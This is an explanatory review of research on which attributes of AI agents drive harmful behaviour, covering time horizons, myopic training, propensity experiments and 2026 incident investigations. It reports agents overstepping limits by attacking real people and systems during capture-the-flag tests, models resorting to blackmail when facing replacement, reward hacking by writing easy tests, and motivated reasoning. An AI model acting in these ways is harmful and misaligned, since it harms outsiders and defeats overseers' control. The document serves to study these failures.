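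METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The agent works without human help throughout every test, so the result depends on its skill and not on how much freedom a company would give it. METR (2026) also notes that none of the tasks then in use involved repeated exchanges with a person. Records of how people use an agent, like those Anthropic collected for Claude Code, are better evidence of its autonomy.

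The time horizon is also different from a planning horizon, which is how far ahead a system weighs the effects of its actions. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals the next problem. An agent might succeed by looking only a few minutes ahead, hundreds of times in a row. A chess engine, by contrast, may look many moves ahead to make a choice in one second.

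The plans decoded in the grid study are a more direct measure. At best, the probe predicted the agent's next move 66 percent of the time and all of its next five moves 7 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent by chance. The agent's activity therefore contained some information about moves several steps ahead. The steep drop could mean that the agent planned only roughly, or that the probe wasn't good enough to decode the rest of the plan.

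The time horizon is a useful measure of trends in ability but an imprecise one for single models. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from under 2 hours to more than 20. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for more uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The estimated doubling rate changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in those times could make individual horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

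Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The results also depend on the kind of work. In METR's note, horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations in its latest tests, and its staff found none of them useful. A long horizon on programming tasks is therefore poor evidence that a model could carry out a long plan whose success can't be checked automatically.

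### Scope and unassigned goals

None of these methods measures the scope of a system's goals. Mazeika and colleagues come closest. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums paid up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which a reward *n* months away is worth 1/(1 + *kn*) of the same reward now. If *k* is 0.1, a reward loses half its value in ten months but is still worth 14 percent after sixty. Under the exponential discounting used earlier, a reward that lost half its value every ten months would be worth less than 2 percent after sixty months.

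The difference could matter a great deal. In the off-switch example, the total value of an endless run of days is unlimited under hyperbolic discounting, so a system that valued its units this way would resist however large the fixed loss from doing so. But GPT-4o's answers about money may only reflect how people tend to answer such questions. They also concern how far into the future a preference extends, not how much of the world it covers.

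Behaviour alone often can't reveal a goal's scope. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if today's actions affect next week only through their effects on tomorrow, a system will score at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week. This helps researchers detect a long-term goal without waiting for its results, but it doesn't show how far ahead the goal extends. A gardener who waters seedlings tonight may want healthy seedlings tomorrow or tomatoes in August. We could find out by telling the gardener that builders will clear the bed in July. Researchers could similarly tell a coding agent that its project will end next month and see what it stops doing, though this works only if the agent believes them.

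Goals that nobody assigned are just as hard to measure. The grid study includes a small example of something like one. When the researchers left a key in a grid with no door, the agent picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards it. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. They could detect this tendency only because they had thought to put a key there. Finding goals that nobody has thought of would mean searching a very large set of possibilities, and MacDermott and colleagues have tried this only for goals about which square of a small grid to stand on.

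## What happens to harmful behaviour when one attribute changes?

Ideally, a researcher would test whether an attribute makes an agent dangerous by changing only that attribute and comparing how often the agent does harm before and after. The studies below approximate this by changing something close to an attribute, such as the number of steps that training rewards, the goal in the agent's instructions, or what the agent reads about its target.

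### Rewarding one step at a time

An agent that looks further ahead can cheat in more elaborate ways. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested whether a shorter horizon in training prevents this, using a form of myopic training in which an overseer supplies the foresight.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest total of present and future reward,

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …,

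where γ is the discount factor. MONA favours the action with the highest *r*₁ + *a*, where *a* is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

In an example with invented rewards, a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and can earn up to 1 for each. The first reward depends only on whether the tests are correct, so thorough and easy tests both earn 0.9. The program then passes 60 percent of the thorough tests, earning 0.6, or all of the easy ones, earning 1. With no discounting, ordinary training credits the choice of tests with the sum of both rewards, which is 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for easy ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA credits the choice with only the first reward, which is 0.9 either way, so it does not favour easy tests.

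The first of the three experiments used this task with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Under MONA, it earned less reward and wrote better programs. Both versions tried the cheating strategy during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

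In the second experiment, the same model reviewed loan applications. It first had to summarise each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched whether the applicant had money left over only 70 percent of the time. The ordinary agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although its summaries hardly ever triggered a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent could without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

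The third experiment comes closest to changing a planning horizon by degrees. An agent on a small grid has to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects the box going in. The agent's reward is 1 for each box, minus 0.01 for each step. If it interferes with the camera, it can push in a second box. For example, pushing in one box in 10 steps would give a reward of 0.9, while interfering with the camera and pushing in two boxes in 30 steps would give 1.7. An agent trained with a horizon of one step did the job as intended, and cheating became more likely as the horizon grew. But when the overseer's estimates were made less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job at all. A developer with poor oversight therefore has to find a horizon that is long enough for the agent to do the job but too short for it to cheat.

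These comparisons are unusually clean because both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far back they counted each reward. But in one version of the loan task, the cheating came back even though the horizon was still one step. In that version, the approval came from letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking how well it did. A short horizon helped only as long as no reward depended on what an action led to.

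The experiments also didn't measure how far ahead the trained models planned. MONA removes a reason for training to produce long schemes, but a model might pick them up elsewhere, for instance from a character that its developers gave it. The two experiments with language models had only two steps each and used a model that is now old. MONA doesn't reduce the reward for cheating that takes a single step, like telling users what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues also expect MONA to reduce performance, because an overseer may reject good actions. For example, one of AlphaGo's most famous moves looked like a blunder to experts, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for the systems of 2025, but as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer judge by their results.

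### Goals, threats and instructions

If the argument about power-seeking is right, an agent should also misbehave more when its goal conflicts with what people want, or when people plan to replace it. In an Anthropic experiment on this, published by Lynch and colleagues in 2025, language models managed email at fictional companies, and some resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. The researchers varied the goal conflict and the threat of replacement, and found that each increased misbehaviour.

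Like many studies of rare behaviour, this one used scenarios that its designers had adjusted to bring the behaviour out. This can show that the behaviour is possible, but it makes comparisons unreliable. Suppose researchers write twenty versions of a scenario that includes a threat, and the true rate of misbehaviour in each is 5 percent. If they run each version twenty times, the worst one will probably show at least three cases, or 15 percent. If they then remove the threat from that version and rerun it, the rate will probably drop towards 5 percent, even if the threat had no effect.

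Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem in a larger successor, *Propensity Inference*. They tested 23 models, up to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, in 11 scenarios, for a total of 628,653 runs. In each run they set twelve features of the scenario randomly and independently, including the assigned goal, the conflict and the threat. When they had to adjust a scenario to get any misbehaviour, they tested the adjustment on random combinations of features, not just the most provocative one.

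They report each effect as an odds ratio, the factor by which a feature multiplies the odds of misbehaviour. An odds ratio of 2 raises a rate from 1 to 2 percent, or from 33 to 50 percent. Four features had the largest effects:

- whether the instructions gave the model a goal of its own, such as putting business results first
- whether that goal conflicted with what people in the scenario wanted
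- whether the instructions told the model to avoid actions that people wouldn't want
- whether the instructions told it to act independently or to consult people

Goals and conflicts also had consistent effects. Where either one clearly affected a model's behaviour in a scenario, it increased misbehaviour in 92 percent of cases. Threats to the AI had less consistent effects. More capable models tended to react more strongly to a conflict, though individual models varied a lot.

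One feature was whether misbehaviour could achieve anything, which directly tests whether the models chose their actions for the results. In some runs it couldn't. For example, a model could hide evidence of cheating by another copy of itself, but a person was independently reviewing the same records. An agent that misbehaves to achieve something should stop when it can't succeed, yet this feature had only a small effect. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues take this as some evidence that the more striking parts of the story influenced the models more than the likely consequences did. They admit that the clues about consequences were subtler than the paragraphs about conflicts and threats, so the models may have missed them.

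The effect of goal conflict may be less alarming than it looks. It was especially large for the Claude 4.5 models in a scenario where a user asks for an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. These models practically always sent the email when there was no conflict, but often asked the user for clarification first when there was one. The study counted asking as misbehaviour because the email was urgent, though a careful human assistant might have asked too.

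The study also can't show whether a conflict and a threat are worse together than their separate effects suggest. Its statistical model multiplies the odds by one number for each feature. For example, the rate might be 2 percent with neither, while a conflict doubles the odds and a threat multiplies them by 1.5. The model would then predict triple the odds with both, or a rate of about 6 percent. The true rate could be 40 percent, but the model has no term for an extra effect when both are present. Measuring that effect requires comparing runs with neither, with each alone and with both.

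These changes all altered the scenario rather than the model. They show that the content of an agent's goal matters, but they don't show how a system without goals would behave. The instructions to act independently also differ from real autonomy, because they change what the model reads without changing whether anyone is supervising it. Telling the models that a person would review their actions had less effect than telling them to consult people.

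### Telling an agent that its target is real

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was testing agents on a "capture the flag" exercise, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated person's software project and created fake accounts to press that person to accept it. In its reasoning, the agent referred to the project's maintainer as a "persona". UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm came of it.

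If the agent attacked because it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the incident. A model can only read so much text at once, so agents on long tasks periodically replace the record of their work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer was a real person or that the agent was on the real internet. They then either let the agent continue, with another program simulating the results of its actions, or asked it about the situation.

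After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but its attack rate didn't fall. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, which would be unlikely if the true rate were below about 89 percent. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The prohibition therefore changed its behaviour far more than the facts that justified it.

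Five other models also frequently attacked while answering that the attack would harm real people: Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. The result depends somewhat on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but slight or absent for the rest.

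Most tests of situational awareness ask a model questions about its circumstances, and Mythos 5 would have done well on such a test after a few clarifications. Carlsmith's argument also requires a system to use that knowledge when it plans, and a model can evidently have the knowledge without doing so. So a high score doesn't show that a system would plan around its off switch, and teaching a system about the harm it could do may not make it careful.

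The gap has at least three possible explanations. The agent might not consider the question while it works, and between 43 and 89 percent of the attacks, depending on the model, involved no explicit reasoning about harm. It might consider the question and not care enough about the answer. Or its reasoning might favour whatever conclusion lets it continue, which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues call "motivated reasoning" and think likely for Mythos 5. They counted 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. One was that the maintainer's profile mentioned AI coding tools, as many real programmers' profiles do. Another was that the date was 2026, which was the correct year. All of the bad arguments they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas a model that was merely confused should have made some mistakes in the other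 direction.

### A second set of replays

Anthropic ran similar replays for an incident in one of its own tests. Mythos 5 was supposed to work offline, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. The model published malicious software in a public library of Python programs, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later showed other copies of the model the result of each action in isolation, and they judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the agent had clearly made that judgment for about 1 percent.

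Adding evidence that the internet was real also changed the agent's statements more than its actions. Just before the agent committed to publishing the software, its reasoning mentioned that the target might be real in about 88 percent of runs with the evidence, compared with about 11 percent without it. The agent acted outside its permitted environment about 45 percent of the time with or without the evidence.

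But one line stating outright that the agent had reached a live computer on the public internet reduced attacks by the original route to zero. This seems to contradict the AISI result, in which 16 clarifications had no effect. Timing could explain the difference. The line appeared before Mythos 5 had committed to the plan, whereas the AISI clarifications came when it was about to submit its malicious code. The teams also counted differently, with AISI treating even preparation as continuing the attack. Anthropic's zero covers only the original route, and in 22 percent of its runs with the line, the agent looked for a simulated way to publish the software. The safest conclusion is that telling an agent its target is real can stop an attack, but the statement has to be very explicit and probably has to come early.

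The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attack less, but this may not be because they are safer. Among the OpenAI models tested, the newer ones attacked more. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
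| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Situational awareness can lower the measured rate of harm when a model suspects that its behaviour is being tested, and raise it when a model concludes that nothing it does is real. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2 percent of runs. Later Claude models did so much more often, and they may have behaved well because they suspected a test. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might have been more careful on the real internet.

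The models also gave different reasons for not attacking. Opus 5 and its successors mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the exercise. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero may reflect a lack of opportunity. Its rate could rise if it had more skill or more ways to act.

### Which attributes did the agents in the incidents have?

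Anthropic's investigation covers four incidents, all in capture-the-flag exercises from the same outside supplier. The table adds the one at AISI.

| Agent | What it did | Did its reasoning treat the target as real? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, at AISI | tried to get malicious code into an unrelated project | no |
| Mythos 5, at Anthropic | published malicious software and got into a company's database | briefly, then no |
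| Opus 4.7 | copied and deleted data at a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's | yes, but as part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | broke into unrelated accounts | no at first, then yes, and it stopped |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet examined this closely |

The agents' profiles were otherwise much alike. The exercise gave each agent a goal, which it pursued through many steps, changing its approach when something failed. Each had wide affordances, with internet access and without the safeguards that normally block hacking. The agents were also highly autonomous. Anthropic's runs took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and nobody approved individual actions. Their goals seem to have been narrow in scope, since Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the exercise.

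That similarity is the main reason we can't tell from the incidents which attribute was responsible. If every agent that did harm was goal-directed, autonomous and well equipped, the harm might depend on all three or any one of them. Situational awareness did vary, but so did the model and the exercise. Replays partly solve this problem for Opus 4.7. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. It already knew that its target was real and had lacked only the knowledge that the target was off limits. The internal model is less reassuring than the table suggests, because it kept attacking in most replays.

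Investigators also study incidents because something went wrong in them. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious as these four, but most of those agents never had the opportunity to do anything similar. AISI's test is a better comparison because many runs used the same exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the behaviour in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, leaving one case in the 79 runs of other models. So the environment alone can't explain the behaviour, but we don't know which of the many differences between the models does.

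Testers' own choices also contributed. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and had not instructed its agents to stay off it. The institute said that its "evaluation design choices and specific configurations" had enabled the incident "to some degree", according to The Record. The clearest causal claim about any of these cases concerns affordances, since an agent without an internet connection could not have attacked anyone online.

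### Imitation and reward, or over-persistence?

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September 2026, Bengio attributes that year's incidents to two general causes. First, models pick up goals such as self-preservation by imitating human text, a concern that also motivates his Scientist AI design. Second, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned reward, and after training the model keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming and searches for the actions most likely to earn them. Bengio expects such systems to seek survival and control as instrumental goals, and to cooperate with other agents whose goals overlap with theirs. He predicts that this behaviour could become more severe as models become more capable, because they search better.

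A more modest explanation is over-persistence, meaning that the agents wanted only to finish the exercise and training had made them too reluctant to give up. Anthropic calls something close to this "recklessness", a tendency to keep working on a task even when that could do harm.

The best evidence for over-persistence comes from a replay in which Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The agent stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder came right before its next action, 55 percent when it had taken one more turn in between, and 40 percent after three turns. Without a reminder it never stopped. The instruction was the same each time, so it apparently had less effect the more work the agent had done since receiving it. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two models it examined closely. An agent with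 a secret, lasting plan would have no obvious reason to drop it after a reminder and resume it three turns later.

Over-persistence also fits the agents' restraint in other respects. In Anthropic's four incidents, no agent tried to hide its actions or work with other agents, and some tried to abandon the exercise. Mythos 5, however, looked for money to pay for something its attack required. That is an instrumental goal, as Bengio's account predicts, although it served only the task at hand. Bengio also has other incidents in mind, in which agents coordinated and tried to avoid detection. Over-persistence can explain these if coordination and secrecy helped to finish a task, but the explanation becomes less modest the more such behaviour an agent shows.

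The two accounts overlap, because rewarding agents for finishing tasks is an obvious way to make them persist. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reasoned their way to whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but they call their evidence indirect. Anthropic, which has access to the training data, found examples of such reasoning during reinforcement learning, but such reasoning didn't become more common as training went on. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the reward explanation. No experiment here tests the part about imitation.

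The accounts predict different behaviour once the task no longer requires an attack. Researchers could test this by replaying an incident and giving the agent the hidden data halfway through. An agent that was only persisting at its task should stop and leave the outside systems alone. If the agent instead kept its access or tried to extend it, that would suggest it had come to value access for other purposes. The result would also affect the choice of remedy, because frequent reminders and clear stopping rules should help against over-persistence, but an agent with wider goals might follow them only while someone was checking.

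### How strong is the evidence for each attribute?

The confidence column rates how well the evidence supports the stated effect. None of these studies varied coherence or the scope of an agent's goals.

| Attribute | Study | Effect on harmful behaviour | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning horizon | Farquhar and colleagues | rewarding single steps prevented cheating that takes several steps, unless approval depended on results | high for the three small tasks, low for current agents |
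| Goal-directedness | Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues | an assigned goal, or a conflict with people's goals, usually increased misbehaviour | moderate |
| Goal-directedness, as self-preservation | Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues | threats of replacement increased misbehaviour less consistently | low to moderate |
| Autonomy | Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues | instructions to act independently increased misbehaviour | moderate for instructions, low for actual supervision |
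| Situational awareness | Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues; Anthropic | knowing that a target was real often changed a model's answers but not its actions | moderate for Mythos 5, low for other models |
| Affordances | Anthropic | without internet access, the agents could not have reached outside systems | high for these incidents, though no experiment varied it |
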